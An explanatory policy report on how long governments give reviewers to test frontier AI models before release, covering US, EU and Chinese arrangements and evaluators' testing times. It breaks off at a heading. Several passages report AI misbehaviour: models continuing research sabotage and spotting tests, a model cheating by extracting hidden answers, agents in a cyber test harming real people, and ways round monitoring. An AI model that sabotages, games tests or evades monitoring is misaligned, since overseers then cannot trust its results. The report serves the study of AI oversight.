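# Deadlines for Pre-Deployment AI Review: Speed Against Scrutiny

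## What is a review deadline, and what can happen when it runs out?

A review deadline limits the time that a public body may spend examining something before its owner can go ahead. Legislatures set such limits for landfill permits and company mergers, among other things, so that applicants do not wait indefinitely. Governments have begun to ask AI developers for access to their most powerful models before release, but how long that access should last is disputed. Almost no AI review has yet run under a binding deadline, so most of the evidence about what deadlines do, and most of the vocabulary, comes from older fields.

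### What a reviewer does with the time

In a pre-deployment review, a government body or an outside evaluator examines an AI model before the developer releases it. The main government reviewer in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

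Part of the work is testing what the model could do for someone with bad intentions. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments for developers, names four risks that every assessment must cover: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In spring 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Evaluators want to test models without their protections because the aim is to find the worst a model can do. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Under the EU code, adequate access for outside evaluators can include the version with the fewest safety measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment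 External Safety Testing* (2025).

Evaluators then attack the model's safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. MLex reported in *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) that by December 2025 AISI had broken the safeguards of all the models it had tested, more than 30, but that doing so took 40 times longer than two years before. The increase is good for the public, but it makes it harder for reviewers to finish in a fixed number of days. If time runs out before the testers find a jailbreak, they can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or the test was too short.

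A model's behavior needs separate tests, because a model that can do something harmful may never do it unprompted. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, tested four Anthropic models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company. None began sabotaging the research on its own. When testers started a model partway through a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. All the models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked, which weakens the evidence that they wouldn't sabotage research in real use.

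The rest of the review consists of reading documents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories of the EU code must submit a report before release on the risks they found and what they did about them. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) expect document review to expose gaps such as a developer testing its defences only against weak attacks. Documents don't reveal every flaw, though. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic examining how the company monitors the AI agents its staff use. METR found that changing a single software setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring altogether. It thought some of the flaws it found would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

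### The parts of a review clock

A review deadline gives a reviewer a fixed period to reach a decision, counted from a defined starting event. Whoever writes one has to decide what starts the period, how long it runs, what stops it, who may extend it and what happens when it expires. The Arizona statute *Failure to act on application as approval* settles nearly all of this in four sentences. A state official has sixty days from filing to approve or deny an application, which counts as filed only once the official has received all the required information. The official and the applicant may agree on more time, and if the official calls a hearing, the period runs to whatever date the official sets. If the period ends without a decision, the application counts as approved the next day.

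A "30-day review" could allow quite different amounts of testing depending on what starts the clock. In Arizona, as in many permit systems, the clock starts only after a completeness check, in which the reviewer confirms that the submission contains what is required. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Agency Decision Deadlines* sets the same condition for certain waste permits, counting the first day only once the agency has everything in the required form. A reviewer can therefore gain time by asking for more documents before the clock starts. For an AI model, the clock could start when the developer sends its documents, when testers first get working access, or when they receive the version without safeguards.

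A review period can span more calendar days than its stated number, or be extended. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio (2020) explain in *Silence of the EU authorities* that periods under EU rules include weekends and public holidays unless the law specifies working days, so 25 working days come to at least five weeks. Illinois extends its 90-day period to 180 days if the law requires a public hearing or if the application is to develop a landfill. A review can also have no fixed end. Charnock and colleagues describe flexible reviews, which finish when the evaluators have met agreed criteria, and continuous reviews, in which evaluators stay at the company. They acknowledge that a fixed period lets both sides plan and may make developers more willing to take part. But they prefer continuous review, partly because a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from following up a surprising finding.

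Stopping the clock means pausing the count, usually while the applicant supplies missing information. Lawyers call this tolling. Some laws restart the count instead. An older opinion of the Florida Attorney General quotes a licensing law under which the state's 90 days could run from when it received information it had requested, rather than from the original application. Applicants can also restart the clock by withdrawing a request and submitting the same one again, which is known as withdraw and refile.

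Depending on the arrangement, the reviewer, both sides together or a court can extend a deadline. Model rules that a network of European academics drafted in 2014 would let an authority extend its usual three months in complex cases, provided it gave reasons and told the applicant when to expect an answer. AI evaluators have so far had to ask the developer for more time. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they planned two days on site but got six because OpenAI agreed to further visits. An evaluator that needs the company's agreement has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

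### What expiry can mean

Agencies miss deadlines often enough for the last choice to matter. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites a government audit that found the US Environmental Protection Agency was late on 256 of 338 actions required by the Clean Air Act. Many of those actions were far bigger jobs than reviewing a single application, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an agency reviewing AI systems would be late. But it does show that setting a deadline in law doesn't guarantee a decision by that date.

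The default rule is what the law says happens if the clock runs out without a decision. European countries differ on it. Judges at ACA-Europe's *Seminar in Riga on 27 April 2023* (2023), a meeting of the continent's highest administrative courts, described systems in which an authority's silence means yes, systems in which it means no, and systems in which it means neither. The main possibilities are these:

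- Approval. If the European Commission lets its deadlines in merger control pass, the law treats its silence as a decision in the companies' favour, Athanasiadou and Eliantonio report. This is deemed approval.
- Refusal. In Malta a request that the administration has not answered within two months counts as refused, according to the country's replies to an ACA-Europe questionnaire.
- Loss of the power to object. Under section 401 of the US Clean Water Act, a state that does not act in time (a year at most) on a request to certify a federally licensed project gives up its say over that project.
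- A right to sue for a decision. Article 265 of the EU's main treaty lets people take an EU institution to court for failing to act, without turning the silence into a yes or a no.
- No consequence. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is Executive Order 14409, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models, and attaches no legal effect to the end of that period.

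Deemed approval is easy to confuse with a reviewer's loss of the power to object. Deemed approval gives the applicant a permit, but when a reviewer loses its power to object, the applicant still needs whatever other permissions the law requires.

Some versions of deemed approval are softer. Under the New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules' *Permits by Default*, if the department misses its deadline on a wetlands permit, the applicant may write to ask it to issue the permit, which at least alerts officials that they are late. Florida's Attorney General advised that a licence granted by default did not excuse its holder from the agency's other rules. The judges in Riga also discussed whether an authority may later reach a different decision from the one its silence implied. That question has practical importance for AI, since testers may finish an experiment a week after the deadline.

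Legislatures can also force a decision by choosing a default that neither the applicant nor anyone else involved wants. American lawyers call strong defaults of this kind "hammers", and *Statutory Hammers* (2026) argues that Congress should use more of them. Wu gives examples from rulemaking. A 1984 law banned certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency issued rules for them in time, so companies that relied on those methods had a strong reason to want the agency to finish. Another law withheld part of some transport offices' budgets until they issued a rule.

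### Two errors and two pressures

A reviewer can err by approving a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. The first mistake is usually more visible. If a released model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the incident has a date, victims, and a record of which official cleared the model. The harm from a delay is much harder to trace. A hospital that would have found its security hole sooner with the new model never learns what it missed. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to take longer than the risk justifies, and this is the best argument for having deadlines.

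The argument has limits. The developer knows about the delay and roughly what it costs, and can complain to politicians. Some harms from a released model will also be hard to trace to it, because attackers seldom disclose which software they used.

The default rule determines which mistake an overstretched reviewer makes by doing nothing. If tests are unfinished at the deadline, treating silence as approval allows a dangerous model to be released, while treating it as refusal keeps a harmless one off the market. If the rule gives a right to sue, the model stays on hold until a court steps in, and even that may not settle the matter. Wu notes that judges in the United States can generally order an agency to act but cannot tell it what to decide.

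A reviewer is captured when its judgement bends towards the interests of those it reviews, which can happen without bribery. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work inside a company for a long time may lose some independence, and suggest that colleagues who do not work there check their findings. Wu points out that capture can also slow an agency down, since an industry may prefer that a rule never appear.

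Litigation risk is the chance that someone will challenge a decision, or a failure to decide, in court, together with the cost of that challenge. Deadlines tend to raise this risk. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) found in *Deadlines in administrative law* that a deadline makes a lawsuit against an agency more likely to get past the preliminary stages and more likely to succeed. But a reviewer that hurries to avoid a lawsuit over lateness may then have to defend a thinly reasoned decision.

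### How far a model resembles a building project

Infrastructure permitting (the approval of pipelines, power lines, landfills and similar projects) is a useful comparison for AI review. The applicant submits a long, technical file, knows far more about the project than the official reviewing it, and loses money while waiting. These conditions make a deadline attractive but also make it hard for the reviewer to finish on time. However, AI models differ from building projects in three ways, and each affects how far the evidence from permitting applies to AI.

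First, a model can change during its review. A pipeline's route may also shift a little while officials study it, but further training can alter a model's behaviour. AISI, for example, ran its sabotage tests on pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Charnock and colleagues report that during the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. A reviewer who starts early may therefore describe a version that the developer never releases. Waiting for the final version avoids that problem but leaves less time for the review.

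New versions of AI models also arrive within months, while a power line stands for decades. On 1 April 2026, Souly and colleagues published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which covers tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By the end of that month, AISI had posted results for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A three-month delay is a small part of a power line's working life but could be a large part of a model's, so AI developers have more to lose from each week of review. Reviewers may also receive the next model before they have finished reviewing the last.

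The third difference is whether a model can be withdrawn after release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet can switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot get the copies back. The European Commission has had the power to order a model's recall since August 2026, but a recall cannot remove every copy from private computers. If testers find a problem after the deadline, the developer can still withdraw a hosted model, though this does not repair harm already done. When the weights have been published, testers can do little more than warn people.

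## What deadlines do governments set or propose for reviewing AI models?

Most American proposals for reviewing AI models set the review period by counting back from a release date the developer chooses, and the developer can release the model without waiting for an answer. In a permit system, the review period starts when the application is complete, and the applicant has to wait for a decision. The AI proposals specify how long the government may examine a model, but not whether it must reach a decision. At the start of October 2026, every such arrangement in force in the United States was voluntary, and the bills that would make early access compulsory had stalled in Congress.

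### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides this based on classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences.

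The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, which may be weeks before the public does. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. The extra wait has some safety value, because if a partner finds a serious flaw, the developer can fix it before everyone else gets the model. But the order doesn't guarantee government testers any access during that phase, so they would depend on the developer to keep it open.

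The words "up to" make 30 days the maximum, so a developer could hand over its model three days before the partners get it and still comply with the order. The order also sets no time limit for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. It has no rule for pausing or extending the 30 days, so testers who need longer have to ask the developer.

When the period ends, the developer may release the model, even if the testers have found problems or have not finished. The order bars using the framework to create a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" system, and nobody can enforce the order in court. Hayes and colleagues find no penalty for a developer that does not take part and no power to delay a release. They add that the federal government is a major customer for many of these systems, so a company that refuses may lose business.

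The order also selects models only by their cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. More detailed rules may exist, since an official told CBS News in early August that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration had still not published it by 6 October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

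### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, compared with 30 in the signed version. Some industry officials wanted 14. According to BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut only a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order was substantially the same.

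Accounts differ on whether the 90-day review would have been compulsory, but the better evidence is that it was voluntary. BGR, which compares the two versions in some detail, describes the draft's review window as voluntary. So does *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, a 29 May issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published after Politico had obtained the draft. Transformer reported that officials were trying to rescue the order and were considering either changing the language on the 90-day review or dropping the voluntary process altogether.

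The confusion may come from other options officials were discussing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on the most advanced models, according to Transformer. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that senior officials had even considered a mandatory licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines.

None of these accounts gives a technical reason for 90, 30 or 14 days. The final number seems to have come from bargaining rather than an estimate of how long the tests take. The cut also changed less than it seems to, because a developer could still have offered 14 days under a voluntary ceiling of 90.

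### Warner's two Senate bills

In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed making access compulsory. His bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before its commercial release. Developers would have to hand over everything needed to run the model, including its weights. This would give the NSA much more access than a login to the finished product, and let it run tests on its own computers.

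*A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes this as mandatory testing led by the NSA, though only the access is mandatory. The NSA would send the developer security guidance based on its tests, but the developer could ignore it, and the NSA would have no deadline for finishing the tests. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (King & Spalding, 2026) notes that release wouldn't depend on the tests being complete. It also finds no rule for what happens if 21 days prove too short, and no procedure for settling disagreements over the results.

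The bill would also have the NSA set up a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could check how a new model affects their systems before its release. Unless developers handed models over early, those operators would have to fit their tests into the same 21 days as the NSA's own testers. The bill also leaves open whether further training during that period would restart it, so a developer might argue that a model it had changed in the third week was still the one it submitted in the first.

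It is also uncertain which models would need review. S.5061 covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board would work out how to test for that. A developer would need to know whether its model is covered more than 21 days before release, but the bill sets no deadline for telling it.

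A developer that failed to provide access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that the model was available without the NSA's guidance, and a court could impose more. The minimum is small for the largest companies. Transformer reported in May that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or roughly $129 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 0.1% of its daily revenue. The developer could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a formal notice, though withdrawal would do little if the developer had already published the weights.

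By September, Warner had proposed a longer review period and a different reviewer. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would also need safety plans, and would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in imminent danger. Roll Call doesn't mention any duty to wait for the board's approval. But the board would have more influence than the NSA would under S.5061, because it could set technical standards that developers would have to follow.

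Both of Warner's periods are minimums, while the executive order's 30 days is a maximum. The 21-day bill could therefore give testers more time than the order, under which a developer may offer only a few days or none.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the 45-day bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal rules to deal with the patchwork of state AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily. In Roll Call's account, he did not object to the 45 days.

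Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). On the day of Cruz's objection, the White House had released a joint commitment, signed by Trump and technology executives, that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The document said it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

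Other senators have gone further than Warner, with a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block makes the default rule far more important, because someone then has to decide whether a model stays off the market while a late review continues. But the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election.

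Republican senator Josh Hawley also supports compulsory testing before release. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), his 2025 bill would give the Energy Department 90 days after the bill became law to set up its testing programme. This is not a time limit for reviewing models. Companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum.

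### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), relies on repeated audits instead of a waiting period before each release. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July after negotiating an earlier draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the duties increase with the developer's size.

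Neither of the main requirements before deployment would give a reviewer time to examine a model. A developer would have to publish a report on the model's risk assessments and their results, but could do so at the moment of release. Larger developers would also need a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. That statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not the safety of a particular model, and the department would not have to approve it.

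Independent verification organisations would provide the closer scrutiny. These are private auditors that need a licence from the Commerce Department and have to show that they are independent of the industry. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain one. The auditor would assess whether the company's whole system for managing catastrophic risk was adequate, and would report at least every six months. After each report, the company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to the recommendations, and the auditor would have another seven to judge whether the response was enough.

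Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7, according to Transformer. At that pace, a company could release four models in the six months between two reports. Two provisions in the bill partly address this gap. If an auditor concluded that its last favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time. But the developer wouldn't have to delay a release until the auditor had finished.

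The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would hold the government to strict deadlines. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to rule. If both used all their time, only five days would remain to issue the final order. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. Government testers would therefore have about six weeks to build a case against a model that might already have millions of users, and if they took longer, the restriction would lapse. For the developer, this works much like deemed approval, except that the model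 may have been on sale before the review period began.

### What governments have done without a clock

The United States restricted a model before the agencies had finished designing the framework. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that was already open to the public. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw public access.

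Bullock objects to how the government acted. Officials were apparently surprised, relied on powers that were not designed for AI and may not have covered the case, and gave the company no due process. He doesn't take a position on whether the restriction was wise, which depends on how serious the underlying security weakness was. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of "haphazard" responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

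The Fable 5 case weakens the assumption that a developer is better off without a review period. A company that releases on its own schedule still risks an abrupt order afterwards, when customers already depend on the model. Thirty days of testing might have prevented the order in this case, but testers could also have missed the weakness. The FRONTIER Act would at least have limited the government's options, because it would make the bill's own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to justify an export control for some other reason.

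Which government tests a model first is also unsettled. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI, a leading British AI safety institute. AISI had tested several earlier Anthropic models before their release, and the refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

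The executive order has no rule about foreign testers. If the American government treated a British institute as one of the "trusted partners", the institute would get the model only after the Americans had finished testing it. A developer in a hurry might then shorten or skip the British review. Letting both test at once would avoid the delay, but the two governments and the company would have to agree on how to share access without leaking the model.

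### The European Union and China

The EU sets deadlines for developers but not for the reviewer. Under Article 52 of its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model meets, or will meet, the test for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets this test once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A company can often predict this before training ends, so the Commission may hear of a model well before its release. But notification doesn't start a review period, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply.

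The EU's voluntary code of practice asks for a full risk report by the time a model goes on the market. The company may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the European Commission's AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. Officials could therefore receive the full report up to three weeks after the model's release, though the Commission could still order a recall at that point.

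China comes closest to setting an ordinary permit deadline. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms sets the filing procedure. A company must file within ten working days of starting its service, and officials then have 30 working days (at least six calendar weeks) to register a complete filing or reject an incomplete one with reasons. The regulation does not treat a filing as approved if officials miss the deadline.

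That period is for checking documents, and it can begin after the service has opened. Chinese regulators also expect companies to register a generative model itself before offering it to the public. The review for that registration is what holds up a release, and the 2023 rules set no time limit for it.

### The clocks side by side

The table sets out the five parts of each clock, with pauses and extensions in one column.

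| Arrangement | What starts or fixes the period | Length | Pauses and extensions | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary, signed June 2026) | Counts back from planned release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | No rule; the developer may agree to more | Developer may release |
| S.5061 (Senate bill, July 2026) | Counts back from commercial release | At least 21 calendar days | No rule | Developer may release; NSA guidance is optional |
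| AI Risk Management and Security Act (blocked in the Senate, September 2026) | Counts back from release | At least 45 days | None reported | No approval requirement reported; the board's standards apply |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary release (House bill, July 2026) | No review period before release | Audit reports at least every six months | Commerce Department may order extra assessments | Release does not depend on an audit |
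| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Starts when the developer receives the provisional order, or when the Secretary issues the final one | 45 days, then 90 | Final orders renewable on a new finding | Restriction lapses |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (the code is voluntary) | Developer learns that the model meets the systemic-risk test; full report due at release | Two weeks to notify | Full report may come 15 business days late | No review period to expire; Commission keeps its powers |
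| China's algorithm filing (in force) | Officials receive the filing | 30 working days | No rule | No deemed approval |

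## How long does it take to evaluate an AI model, and what is lost in a shorter time?

Outside evaluators have usually had one to four weeks with a new model before its release. That is enough to run automated tests and look into some of the results, but evaluators have often left out whole subjects, such as whether the model deceives the people it works for. In June 2026 METR ran a quick set of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and judged that the model probably couldn't reliably carry out research projects lasting several weeks on its own. METR (2026) added that a more confident judgement would need more tests and more information from the developer as well as more time, so a longer review period alone would not be enough.

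### How much time evaluators have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is one person's account of an older model, but it gives reason to doubt that a 30-day review would find every dangerous ability.

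The most detailed public accounts since then come from METR. It had a week with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*. That summer, METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which appears to be the longest documented period for any recent model, according to the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, over two weeks. It had ten business days each for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

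The table also includes METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). An API is a connection that lets evaluators send requests to a model while it runs on the developer's computers. A checkpoint is a version of the model that the developer saved during training.

| Evaluator | Model | Time | Access | What the evaluator could not do or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
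| Outside testers for Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | "A number of weeks" | API | Could not look inside the model |
| METR | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | One week before release | Earlier checkpoint | Did not test the released version |
| METR | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Four weeks before release | Included the model's reasoning | Did not assess alignment or misuse |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks | API, two checkpoints, some visible reasoning | Did not assess alignment or verify OpenAI's answers |
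| METR | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Not stated | API | Could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Not stated | API, final checkpoint, visible reasoning | Could not get a reliable measurement |
| METR | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning | Ran only a few tests of its own |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 10 business days | API | Did not assess alignment or Anthropic's own risk thresholds |
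| METR | Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Findings date from 47 days before release | API, early snapshot | Did not test the released version |

The EU's code of practice recommends more time than METR had in September. An appendix, which miclchen quotes, gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Twenty business days is four calendar weeks. The executive order's 30-day maximum would be barely enough if the developer offered all of it, while the 21 days in Warner's first bill would leave testers a week short. The 14 days that some industry officials wanted is ten business days, the time METR had for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR called both assessments preliminary.

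When evaluators have little time, they rely on what the developer tells them. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its own tests only as a supplement.

An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to make a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time, according to the model's system card (the developer's safety report published with it).

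### Which parts of the work take the time

Automated tests, or benchmarks, are the quickest part of an evaluation. METR's main benchmark measures how long a task an AI agent can handle, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It has about 170 tasks, most of them in software, and the time estimates come mostly from contractors who have done the work. The agent attempts every task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this "50% time horizon" was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

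METR can repeat these tests within days. It received checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 and 7 November 2025. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the newer checkpoint was final, but a day later it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, and the main results it published all date from after the warning. More computing power would speed up testing further, because an evaluator can run many tasks at once. METR could also have used fewer tokens (pieces of text). It allowed the model up to 32 million per attempt, but going beyond about 5 million made only a modest difference.

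METR also saved time by building on its longer evaluation of GPT-5. It checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a small step along the existing trend, then projected that trend six months ahead. Its worst case was a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, which it considered too short for the model to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or surviving on its own. This is a sensible way to review a minor update in two weeks. But it works only if progress stays on trend, and METR acknowledged that it could not rule out a sudden jump.

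Writing new tests takes much longer than running old ones. Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried before could solve, so METR's 38 tasks, which were among its hardest, could not show the limits of the model's abilities. Timing one person on a 20-hour task takes 20 hours of skilled work, plus time to design and check the task, and in late 2025 METR had very few tasks that long. Evaluators can do this work before a review begins, which makes a short deadline less of a problem, but it is difficult to keep up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

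Someone also has to check whether the model cheated. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as possible cheating, and METR staff confirmed 14 of them after review. Counting those 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon by about an hour.

The problem was much worse for GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. Another week of the same tests would probably have produced more cheating, so METR needed tasks on which the model could not cheat.

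Expert work is harder to speed up. Part of it is "elicitation", getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance by giving it better tools. An AI agent works through a scaffold, software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. In METR's early results, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was below an hour in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, compared with more than two and a half hours in METR's. METR couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks during its assessment, so the gap is uncertain. But an evaluator with time to try only the Codex scaffold could have seriously underestimated the model.

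Attacks on safeguards also depend on experts. The time AISI needs to find a jailbreak rose 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A search of several hours fits easily into any of the proposed review periods, but if the time rose 40-fold again, a five-hour search would take 200 hours, or five working weeks for one expert. A reviewer could assign more people, but few have the right skills.

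Accidents in their own tests can also delay evaluators. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people outside the test. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a law had given AISI 30 days from 1 September to test a model's hacking abilities, nearly all of that time would have passed before it could run its most important tests.

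Trials with people take the longest. To find out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, researchers can recruit people without laboratory training, give some the model and others only internet access, and compare how well they do at harmless tasks that need similar skills. Recruitment, safety training and laboratory work can take months, and more computing power can't speed up cell growth. A 30-day review is too short for such a trial, so the reviewer would have to rely on results from an older model and judge how much more help the new one could give.

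Benchmarks are a poor substitute for these trials. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that AI tools gave experienced programmers little or no gain in productivity, even though models could already complete many hour-long tasks in its benchmark. A reviewer who had seen only the benchmark would probably have expected a larger gain.

Some questions require a long investigation inside the company. METR carried out two longer exercises in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worried that future models might learn to hide misconduct from OpenAI's monitoring. It concluded that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration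 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with close access, its evaluators found several plausible interpretations for much of the confidential evidence they saw.

### Why more time may not bring more knowledge

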